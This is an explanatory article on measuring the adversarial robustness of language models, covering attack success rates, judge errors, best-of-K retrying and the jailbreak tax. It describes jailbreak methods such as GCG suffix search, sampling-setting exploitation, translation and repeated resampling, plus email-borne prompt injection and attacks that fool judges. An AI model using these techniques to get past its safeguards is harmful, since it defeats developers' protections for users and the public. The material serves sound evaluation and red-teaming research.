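# Measuring adversarial robustness: separating model capability, attack success, attack cost and defence effect

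## What a robustness score mixes together

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an AI model keeps behaving as its developer intended while someone tries to make it do otherwise. Testers measure it by attacking the model. They draw up a set of goals, such as a list of requests for help with crimes, try to get the model to fulfil each one, and report the share it fulfilled. This share is called the attack success rate (ASR), and it is usually the main result reported in research on attacks against language models.

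Suppose a tester puts 100 harmful requests to a chatbot and reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%. Effective safeguards could explain the low rate, but other explanations fit it equally well.

An attack may fail because the chatbot is bad at the task. If the requests call for malicious code and the chatbot can barely program, it might comply with 90 out of 100 requests but produce working code for only 10. The 80 failures in between are due to poor programming rather than a safeguard, and a more capable successor with the same safety training would produce working code far more often.

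A low attack success rate can also result from a poor attack, when a better one would have succeeded on 80 of the same 100 requests. A strict definition of success lowers the rate too. The same replies might give 10% if success means complete and correct instructions, and 40% if it means anything other than a refusal.

An attack success rate may be low because the tester stopped early. If each try has an independent 10% chance of working, an attacker who makes 20 tries per request will succeed at least once on about 88% of requests, since $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$. This figure is idealised because real tries are not independent, and some requests may fail however often the attacker repeats them. Even so, a success rate measured with one try can badly understate the rate an attacker reaches with many.

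The remaining explanation is the most favourable one: the model was capable, the attack was strong, successes were counted sensibly, the attack budget was large, and the defence worked. Even then, the 10% means little without the same model's figure without the defence. If that figure is 12%, the defence did almost nothing.

These cases differ most in when the attack success rate changes. A 10% rate caused by the model's lack of capability rises when the developer releases a better model, while one caused by a small attack budget rises when queries get cheaper.

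### Models, attackers and judges

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and conform to principles they have chosen. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim of this second stage with the usual phrase "helpful and harmless". An aligned model answers ordinary questions and refuses requests whose answers could cause harm. It can refuse requests it is capable of answering, so an attacker has something to gain by getting around the refusal. Models also refuse harmless requests by mistake, which is called over-refusal.

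The same paper separates two attackers. The first is a malicious user who writes a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The second is a third party who never talks to the model. For example, an honest user asks an AI assistant to go through some emails, one of the emails contains the attacker's instructions, and the assistant follows them instead of the user's. This is called prompt injection, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. NIST calls the email case "indirect" prompt injection because it also uses the term for cases where the user types in the overriding instructions directly.

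Someone or something then has to decide whether the attack worked. This judge may be a person, a rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) distinguishes the criterion a tester really cares about, $s(R;P)$, which is whether response $R$ to prompt $P$ truly gives harmful help, from the judge $J(R;P)$ that the tester uses in practice. Published rates are averages of $J$. One of them needs no attack at all. Write $L(P_i)$ for the model's response to the $i$-th harmful request, sent as it stands. Then

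$$\text{ASR}_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(L(P_i);P_i)$$

is the success rate before anyone has tried to attack. If $\text{ASR}_0$ is already 8%, an attack that reaches 10% has added very little. A high value may also mean that the "harmful" requests were not harmful to begin with, so that the model was right to answer them. Two rates can disagree for either of the reasons that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) keeps apart: they answer different questions, for instance because one tester allowed more tries, or they answer the same question and one judge is less accurate.

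A test needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false because an attacker with no limits could corrupt the model's internal numbers. They recommend assuming, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows everything about the defence except small, replaceable secrets such as a key. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that a threat model should limit the attacker's computational effort.

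### Four quantities and who needs them

The explanations for the 10% correspond to four quantities.

Baseline capability is how well the model does the task when nothing makes it refuse and nobody is attacking it. An attack can make the answers worse, a loss known as the jailbreak tax, so an attacker may get less than this baseline. Attack success is the share of goals achieved with a stated attack, judge and number of tries. Attack cost is how much the attacker uses to succeed, measured in queries to the model, computation, money or human time. Defence effect is the change in attack success or attack cost from adding a defence, with everything else held fixed. For attack success rate (ASR), it is $\text{ASR}_{\text{without}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{with}}$.

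Which of these matters depends on what the evaluation is for. A developer choosing between two safeguards needs to know the defence effect and the resulting over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. A tester who thinks like an attacker wants the success of the strongest attack that the threat model permits, and has little use for averages. As Carlini and colleagues explain in their 2019 guide, if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a determined adversary searches for it.

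A regulator wants to know something closer to "who could do how much harm with this model?", which depends on both capability and attack cost. A jailbreak that needs months of expert work matters less if the regulator is worried about amateurs, and hardly any jailbreak matters if the model can't provide anything dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for roughly this information. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers write down what their safeguards must prevent, and against which threat actors, before gathering evidence, and that outsiders either produce or check that evidence.

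A company buying a model needs to know the attack success against the whole product, filters included, at a budget its own adversaries might plausibly have. It also needs to know how much the protection reduces performance in ordinary use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of image classifiers, points out that a buyer who knows only that a robust model is 84% accurate cannot tell whether robustness lowered accuracy by 2 points or 10.

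A single "robustness" score rarely serves any of these readers. The usual score is $1 - \text{ASR}$. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) justifies this for tasks with a discrete outcome, but only for a fixed family of attacks. A new attack can lower the score without any change to the model.

### How image classifiers kept the quantities apart

The problem was easier when the models under attack were image classifiers, which assign each picture one of a fixed set of labels. In the early 2010s, researchers found that they could make these models mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The field settled on a simple threat model in which pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the attacker may change each one by at most a small amount, often 8, written 8/255.

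With the limit fixed, two numbers describe a classifier $f$. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images it labels correctly. Robust accuracy, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define it, is the share it labels correctly under every permitted change:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right], \qquad \Delta=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255\}.$$

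The sum runs over images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$. An image counts only if no change $\delta$ in the permitted set $\Delta$ produces a wrong label.

Besides constraining the attacker, the limit let readers catch mistakes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large let an attacker turn every picture the same uniform grey. No classifier could then tell the pictures apart, so the 70% could only have come from a weak attack.

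Their own method, adversarial training, sets an attacker and a trainer against each other:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part looks for the permitted change that most increases the classifier's error $L$, and the outer part adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that error. Their results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a limit of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, show how much a well-designed test can reveal:

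| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 99.2% |
| Ordinary | One step | 6.4% |
| Adversarial | None | 98.8% |
| Adversarial | One step | 95.6% |
| Adversarial | 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| Adversarial | 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

All four quantities can be read from the table. Capability is the accuracy with no attack, and the defence reduced it by 0.4 points. The defence effect against the one-step attack is 89.2 points. The last two rows show attack cost. Going from 40 steps per digit to as many as 2,000, up to fifty times the computation, gains the attacker 3.9 points. The classifier's error rate under the strongest of these attacks is 10.7%, which is close to the imaginary chatbot's 10%, but here the reader can see what produced the figure.

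Digits are easier to classify than the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under the strongest attack. With ordinary training, a network of the paper's wider design reached 95.2% on clean images.

RobustBench reports clean and robust accuracy on a public leaderboard, with one limit on pixel changes per contest and a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. In early 2021, the top CIFAR-10 entry had 92.23% clean and 66.58% robust accuracy. The most robust entry that Bunzel lists, in July 2026, has 93.6% and 75.28%. Progress on this narrow problem is slow but visible, and it is hard to claim the same for jailbreaks.

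Croce and colleagues report an upper bound on robust accuracy in the leaderboard because computing the exact value is intractable. A model can therefore look more robust than it is if the attacks missed successful perturbations. For that reason, they barred several types of defence, including randomised ones, that tend to make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much harder to fool. They also acknowledge that resisting tiny pixel changes is necessary but far from sufficient for robustness in the wider sense.

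Bunzel adds that the two numbers usually reported both describe the defended model, so readers can't tell how much clean accuracy was lost to the defence. He measures this with $\Delta_{\text{clean}} = a_m - r$, where $a_m$ is the robust model's clean accuracy and $r$ is that of an ordinary model. Across 186 robust models on four leaderboards, the average gap to an ordinary model of matching architecture ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the leaderboard. The matching is rough, since he had to substitute a related architecture for about half the models.

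When a task has a right answer, papers still report accuracy before and after attack, much as earlier work did with images. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) does this for text classification and similar tasks.

### What changed with language models

According to Schwinn and colleagues, work on language models lacks almost everything that earlier work on classifiers had: clear objectives, generally reliable attacks, standard datasets, open models and a tractable, though incomplete, limit on the attacker.

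Attack success is harder to define for a language model than for a classifier, whose output is a label that is either right or wrong. A language model can produce text of any length, and many replies are neither flat refusals nor dangerous answers, because they attempt the task but get it wrong or are too vague to act on. Developers also disagree about what their models should refuse. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that count reproducing copyrighted text as a safety failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so those models "fail" even without an attacker, and the aggregate score partly reflects a difference in policy. Schwinn and colleagues describe this as alignment and robustness becoming entangled.

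A robustness score also depends on the limits placed on the attacker's inputs. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an essay arguing that research on attacks against language models is not making real progress, explains why the 8/255 limit used for image classifiers has no equivalent for language models. An attack on an image classifier has to stay close to the original picture, because if a picture of a cat is altered until it shows a dog, "dog" is the correct label. Instructions for building a bomb are harmful whatever prompt produced them, so the prompt has no original to stay close to, and researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model. That would be pointless against a classifier, since anyone can train a classifier to be wrong, but a retrained language model may still hold the knowledge the attacker wants.

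The check that exposed the 70% figure is unreliable for language models. An attacker with no pixel limit should always beat an image classifier, so if a defence survives, its evaluation must be faulty. But Schwinn and colleagues observe that, as of early 2025, even unconstrained automated attacks on language models often failed, and skilled people did better by hand. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues built test cases in which they knew a successful input existed, and the best automated attacks of the day still did not find it. A low ASR from such an attack is therefore weak evidence that a model or defence is robust.

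Deciding whether an attack succeeded now requires a judge. Rando and colleagues list several ways this goes wrong when the judge is itself a language model. Many set-ups count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even a useless one. An attack can also fool the judge as well as the target. I think the least obvious problem involves defences. If a developer filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, the filter removes the replies that the judge would have flagged. The defence then scores almost perfectly, even though harmful replies that both models misclassify as harmless still get through. Clean accuracy is also hard to replace, because people use language models for an open-ended range of tasks that no single test set covers.

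Prompt injection is somewhat easier to measure, since a tester can often check directly whether the agent sent an email it should not have. But the attacker has just as much freedom in choosing inputs.

Schwinn and colleagues propose measuring one thing at a time. A developer could, for example, train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives one particular hidden input. The tester then knows that the model has the information and that a successful attack exists, and can recognise success by looking for the key, so any failure is due to the attack alone. They concede that real attackers face products with filters and account monitoring around the model, and that people have broken models with simple rewordings that automated attacks had not found. A field that studied only hidden keys could make steady progress while overlooking both these defences and these rewordings.

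## Attack success: one comparison of two attacks, re-examined

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested a new jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and concluded that theirs was more effective. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft re-examined this comparison and found that the two figures measured different things.

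### One response against 392

GCG appends a string of characters to a harmful request and revises the string over many steps to find one that makes the model comply. Huang and colleagues ran it for 500 steps per request. They then generated a single response to the request with the final string, and used a small classifier they had trained to judge whether that response was a success.

Generation Exploitation changes how the software picks the model's words and leaves the request unchanged. A language model gives a probability for each possible next word. The software can always take the most likely word, or it can draw at random, and settings such as the "temperature" control how often unlikely words come up. For each request, Huang and colleagues generated 8 responses under each of 49 combinations of settings, 392 in all. A second classifier selected the most promising response, and the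 judge assessed that one.

The two reported rates therefore estimate these two quantities:

$$a_{\text{GCG}} = \Pr_{P\sim D}\left[J\big(L(\tau_{500}(P);\phi_0);P\big)=1\right]$$

$$a_{\text{GE}} = \Pr_{P\sim D}\left[\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\ \max_{k\in\{1,\dots,8\}} J\big(L(P;\phi)_k;P\big)=1\right]$$

Here $P$ is a request drawn from a population $D$ of harmful requests, $L(P;\phi)$ is the model's response under settings $\phi$, and $J$ is 1 when the judge labels the response a success. In the first line, $\tau_{500}(P)$ is the request after GCG's 500th step and $\phi_0$ is a single fixed setting. In the second, $\Phi$ is the set of 49 settings, and the two maxima equal 1 if any of the 392 responses succeeds. The second line is slightly simplified because it applies the judge to every response. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment, selecting with the second classifier rather than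 the judge lowered the rate only modestly.

GCG's figure is a one-shot rate, while Generation Exploitation's is a best-of-K rate, with K = 392. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 chances, using the intermediate versions of the request it built along the way. Even then, the two attacks would use different amounts of computation, since GCG does a lot at each step. Without such a test, we can't tell from 0.89 and 0.31 which attack is better.

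### How much retrying adds

The 88% worked out earlier for 20 tries at 10% each is one case of a general rule. If each response to a request has the same chance $p$ of being a success, independently of the others, all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

$$\Pr(\text{at least one success in } K) = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$, so an attack that succeeds in 1% of attempts can have a reported success rate of 98%.

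| Chance per response | 1 response | 50 responses | 392 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 99% | ~100% |

Even if each response had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, sampling 392 responses per request would give an attack success rate of 32%, about what GCG achieved with one response per request.

Real requests differ in how likely they are to succeed, and this strongly affects best-of-K rates. For example, two models could both have a one-shot rate of 20%. If the first always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80, its rate stays at 20% however often the attacker retries. If the second has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each try, its rate is practically 100% with 49 tries.

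Chouldechova and colleagues found a pattern like this when they repeated the 2023 experiment. They used the same 100 requests and 49 settings, but drew 49 responses per request under each setting to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of retrying. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all settings, changing only at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on a single try, but gave a small chance to others that had practically none. With retrying, a 5% chance of success per response becomes a 92% chance of at least one success in 49 responses.

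Huang and colleagues argued that certain settings make models more vulnerable. For the 13B model, the replication suggests that the settings mainly made responses more varied, and that most of the gain came from counting the best of many varied responses. This explanation fits the 7B model less well, because its one-shot rate rose noticeably with temperature.

Requests differ in how likely an attack is to succeed, so no single $p$ can predict the success rate with a larger budget. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the chance of success as unknown and models its spread with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1.

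### Asking again as a baseline

If retrying alone can raise a success rate this much, a jailbreak with many tries should have to beat the unmodified request with equally many tries. In an evaluation of 17 jailbreaks on eight models, however, Junjie Chu and colleagues gave each jailbreak about 50 tries per request but tried each unmodified request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models they tested, the unmodified requests had a success rate of 0.31 and the best jailbreak had a rate of 0.88.

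Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, unmodified, to the same model and drew 50 responses to each at a high temperature. The success rate was 0.83. Many of the 17 jailbreaks had done much worse on this model, most of them below 0.6. The comparison is not exact because Chouldechova's team used a different judge from Chu's, though it expects the two judges to agree on most responses.

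Many of the 160 requests were not harmful, which is another reason to be careful with both 0.83 and 0.88. One of them asks for "tips for successfully using adult dating apps". Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in the "political activities" category with the OpenAI usage policy they were supposed to violate. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and that the other seven were borderline. Requests like these raise the success rate of any method, and also the rate when the requests are sent without an attack.

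*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a later experiment that used more clearly harmful requests and an ordinary temperature. It tested Llama 2 7B on 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection. With one response per request, the plain requests never succeeded according to any of three judges. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% according to a judge that only checks for refusal phrases, and 50% according to a language model that rates how useful the answer is. Llama 2 is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but the experiment shows that a single refusal can be poor evidence that a model will keep refusing. The measured success rate also depends heavily on the judge.

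### Two conditions for comparing rates

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities the rates estimate are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that the observed rates estimate those quantities accurately.

To make the quantities explicit, they propose that testers write down a probabilistic threat model, $\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$. It extends an ordinary threat model with a criterion $s$ for what truly counts as success and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of the attacker's goals. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ include the attacker's resources and access. The tester must also fix a counting rule, which turns the outcomes of individual tries into a verdict on each goal. Huang and colleagues used the same model and judge for both attacks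 but different counting rules, so the comparison failed on coherence, which more requests or tighter error bars would not have fixed.

Researchers use the same name for different counting rules, which makes the rules easy to confuse. Some use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several jailbreak templates works. Others use it for the success rate of the single best template. If three templates each work on a different third of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second 33%. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request only if all $k$ tries succeed, so its rate falls as $k$ grows, whereas a best-of-K rate rises.

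Changing how attack success is counted can also reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one built on nested fictional scenarios by 32 percentage points on the model Vicuna. The rewriting attack could use up to 25 responses, while the fictional one had a single response. When both were limited to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The lower limit also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the experiment does not show how much of the reversal came from the number of responses.

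Comparing attack success rates across kinds of harm raises a similar problem. If a model fails more often on requests about adult content than on requests about crime, it may be weaker on that topic, or the adult-content requests in the test may have been easier to get answered. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the comparison reasonable when both sets of requests reflect what people send to a deployed system, but most test sets come from their designers' own lists.

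### How a judge's errors change the rate

Measurement validity fails when the requests are not really harmful, as with the dating apps, and also when the judge makes mistakes. The effect of those mistakes is simple to work out for one-shot rates. Let $a$ be the true success rate, TPR (true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes. Real successes make up a share $a$ of the responses and contribute $\text{TPR}\times a$ to the reported rate. Failures make up the rest and contribute $\text{FPR}\times(1-a)$. On average, then,

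$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\times a + \text{FPR}\times(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally safe, each with a true rate of 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from both. Yet the expected success rate is 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. The numbers imply the following error rates:

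| | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A reader would conclude that B is considerably less safe. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both, so reporting it would not reveal the problem.

Something like this has happened with real models. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, who developed one of the attacks in Chu's evaluation, scored their results with two judges. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, which reverses the order. They also noticed that both kinds of judge often mistook a certain type of harmless response from Claude 2.1 for a success, which rarely happened with other models.

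If TPR and FPR are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

$$a = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for any test scored by a language model. The correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Lee, Zeng and colleagues estimate the two error rates from a sample of responses labelled by people, and widen the confidence interval to account for uncertainty in those estimates. One of their examples happens to use system B's error rates. With those error rates, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%, and a true rate of zero produces a reported rate of 30%. Narrowing the confidence interval to less than 10 points takes about 200 labelled responses.

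The correction works only if the error rates apply to the responses being scored. Systems A and B show why *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one set of error rates for several models without justification.

### How good the judges are

Early jailbreak papers often used string matching, which only checks for stock refusal phrases. Inflated success rates were common in this period. Yong and colleagues, for example, claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from merely translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this and got responses that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their alternative, StrongREJECT, has a language model decide whether the response is a refusal and rate how specific and how convincing it is:

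$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

The two ratings run from 1 to 5 and are rescaled to between 0 and 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant but completely useless answer.

To test it, Souly and colleagues had five people score 1,361 responses from four models and took the median as the truth. They then compared StrongREJECT and seven other judges with these human scores. Some of the results:

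| Judge | Average error (scores run from 0 to 1) | Agreement on the ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.846 |

The last column is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order as the human scores and −1 means the reverse order. String matching overstated success by almost half the scale and tended to rank the better jailbreaks lower. Part of the reason is the jailbreak tax, which string matching cannot detect.

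A poor judge can overstate how well a translation attack works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that translating requests into four less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when measured by string matching, but 2.7% when measured by a judge using StrongREJECT's instructions. The attack ranked first of eight under string matching and last under the StrongREJECT-style judge. Of 50 Vicuna responses checked, 31 had only translated the request back into English. A third judge, a trained classifier, was not consistently more lenient or stricter than the StrongREJECT-style judge. Its success rate was higher for the translation attack (62.7%) but lower for the fictional-scenario attack (zero, compared with 37.3%).

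The judges that recent work relies on are better, but their errors still matter. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best on both was JADES, which splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each, followed by StrongREJECT. One of the sets consists of 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of them a refusal, of which people counted 73 as successes. Mu's accuracy figures imply that JADES caught 67 of the 73 and wrongly passed 10 of the other 257. The judge from JailbreakBench, a standard test suite, caught 55 and wrongly passed 30. Putting these error rates into the formula shows what each judge would report, on average, at different true rates:

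| True success rate | Reported with JADES | Reported with JailbreakBench's judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.6% | 12.9% |
| 20% | 21.5% | 24.4% |
| 50% | 47.8% | 43.5% |

The distortion is worst for well-defended models, because nearly all their responses are failures and the judge has many chances to pass one by mistake. With JailbreakBench's judge, a tenfold difference between two models (2% against 20%) would look less than twofold. The models would still be ranked correctly if the judge's error rates were the same for both. These error rates were measured on one model's non-refusals and would differ elsewhere. On Mu's other set, which includes refusals and several models, JADES wrongly passed 5.8% of failures, compared with 3.9% on the non-refusals.

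A judge's error rates measured on one set of responses may not hold for another, as a recent industry benchmark shows. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for MLCommons, a consortium that produces standard benchmarks. On a sample of human-labelled responses, their judge missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. By the formula, a judge with these error rates should report at least 37.9% even for a perfectly safe model, but the benchmark reports 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without one. The measured error rates therefore cannot hold for the benchmark's responses and cannot be used to correct its results. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. They rely instead on grades, most of which come from dividing each model's rate by that of a reference model, and argue that this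 cancels errors common to all models. However, division does not remove a constant share of false positives, as the shrinking tenfold difference shows.

### When retries and judge errors combine

The formula for the reported rate assumes one response per request. With best-of-K counting, the judge has $K$ chances to make a mistake, and one false positive is enough to count the request as a success. If a model never gives harmful help but the judge wrongly passes 1% of its responses, independently of one another, then over 392 responses the judge will pass at least one for 98% of requests. A false positive rate of only 0.7% per response would produce the 50% that Llama 2 7B reached over 100 plain resamples, even if every one of those successes were a mistake. There is no evidence that they all were, but a judge that looks very accurate on single responses does not rule it out.

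Generation Exploitation had limited protection against this. Its judge ruled on only one response per request, but the classifier that picked the response was trained in the same kind of way as the judge and probably made some of the same errors. Huang and colleagues did catch one such error. Their judge had passed responses containing only placeholder or end-of-text symbols, so they filtered these out.

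*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines the problem with 6,642 human-labelled responses from four models. A version of StrongREJECT had already counted all of them as successful attacks, but people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. StrongREJECT did well in 2024, but on a very different sample. One attack in the newer study tried up to 10,000 times per request, and keeping only the responses the judge accepted from so many tries tends to collect its mistakes. The paper's conclusion that other judges do little better than a coin flip also applies to these preselected responses, so it doesn't measure their general accuracy.

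False positives can still change how attacks rank. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack that relied most on retrying had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest when each rate was multiplied by the share of passed responses that were actually harmful. The paper recommends collecting several passed responses per request instead of stopping at the first, because it is less likely that all of them are false positives.

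### What a success rate is still good for

Many red-teaming exercises look for examples of bad behaviour rather than measure a rate, so a single success is enough. If a person reads a response and confirms that it gives dangerous help, the weakness exists, regardless of the number of tries or the judge's error rate. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism.

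Best-of-K rates suit an attacker who can retry easily and recognise a good answer, because such an attacker needs only one try to work. A developer worried about this kind of attacker should measure the best-of-K rate at a realistic $K$. The 0.89 estimates how often someone willing to generate 392 responses could get at least one that the judge would pass. One-shot rates suit an attacker who has only one chance, or who cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

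Comparisons are most reliable when a developer uses the same requests, counting rule and judge before and after a single change to a model. Even then, the judge's error rates can shift, for example if the new version refuses in longer, more helpful-sounding prose. The developer could detect this by labelling a sample of responses from both versions by hand.

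## Model capability: how much ability a jailbroken model keeps

Even a judge that made no mistakes could not measure the jailbreak tax, because it is shown only the jailbroken answer and not the one the model could have given without the jailbreak. If the tax is large, an attacker who gets past the refusals reaches only a weakened model, which a developer might count as extra protection.

While building StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues noticed that jailbroken models lose some of their ability. Two later studies measured this loss, and their results look incompatible. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich found that some jailbreaks removed over 90% of a model's accuracy at maths. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic found that the strongest model they tested lost less than 8% of its accuracy on average when jailbroken.

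### Making models refuse harmless questions

The ability a model loses when jailbroken is hard to measure on harmful requests. Few people can tell a good bomb design from a bad one, and testers rarely have a version of the model without refusals to compare against. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions, jailbroke the models and marked the answers.

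The evaluation used 1,000 biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. For maths, it used 1,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems at five levels of difficulty from MATH.

The simplest way to induce refusal was a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that told the model not to answer questions on a topic. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the grade-school problems. The smaller 8B version refused 69.5% and the larger 405B version 78.3%. Nikolić and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) the 8B and 70B models on questions paired with refusals, after which both refused about 95% of the problems.

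These refusals are artificial, so the team also built a test that relies on a commercial model's own safety training. They used GPT-4o to reword the grade-school problems to sound harmful while keeping the same numbers and answers, for example by replacing apples with bombs. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the resulting set, EvilMath, without any extra instruction.

A model might also fail an EvilMath problem because the rewording garbled it or because the subject was so odd. "The Jailbreak Tax" checks for this with UnicornMath, which rewords the problems around strange but harmless subjects such as unicorns and magic potions. It keeps an EvilMath problem only if the model can solve the UnicornMath counterpart. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the original grade-school problems but only 52.0% of the UnicornMath ones, and without the check, a drop of that kind could have been blamed on a jailbreak.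 The check may slightly inflate the measured tax, meaning the accuracy lost to the jailbreak, because a model that solves a certain problem only half the time can pass the check by luck and then fail the EvilMath version for unrelated reasons.

There was little sign that making the models refuse had itself damaged them. The 8B model fine-tuned to refuse maths scored 84.6% on questions about social science and the humanities, compared with 83.6% before fine-tuning.

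### How success, capability and tax combine

Let $p$ be a question with correct answer $y$, $f$ the model that refuses it, and $f_{\text{base}}$ the same model without the induced refusal. Let $A(f,p)$ be the response that a jailbreak obtains, with $\bot$ standing for a refusal. Nikolić and colleagues define four quantities:

$$\text{JailSucc} = \Pr[A(f,p)\neq\bot]$$

$$\text{JailUtil} = \Pr[A(f,p)=y \mid A(f,p)\neq\bot]$$

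$$\text{BaseUtil} = \Pr[f_{\text{base}}(p)=y]$$

$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil}-\text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

Jailbreak success is the share of questions for which the jailbreak gets any answer at all. Jailbroken utility is the share of those answers that are correct, and baseline utility is the model's baseline capability, measured as accuracy. The tax is the fraction of baseline utility that the jailbreak destroys. (At one point Nikolić and colleagues describe a success as a correct answer in the required format. That would make jailbroken utility 100% by definition, so their reported losses only make sense under the formula, where any non-refusal counts.)

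Jailbroken utility leaves out refusals so that the tax doesn't depend on how often the jailbreak works. If refusals counted as wrong answers, a jailbreak that got through on 20% of questions and left those answers intact would appear to destroy 80% of the model's ability, the same as one that always got through but ruined four answers in five.

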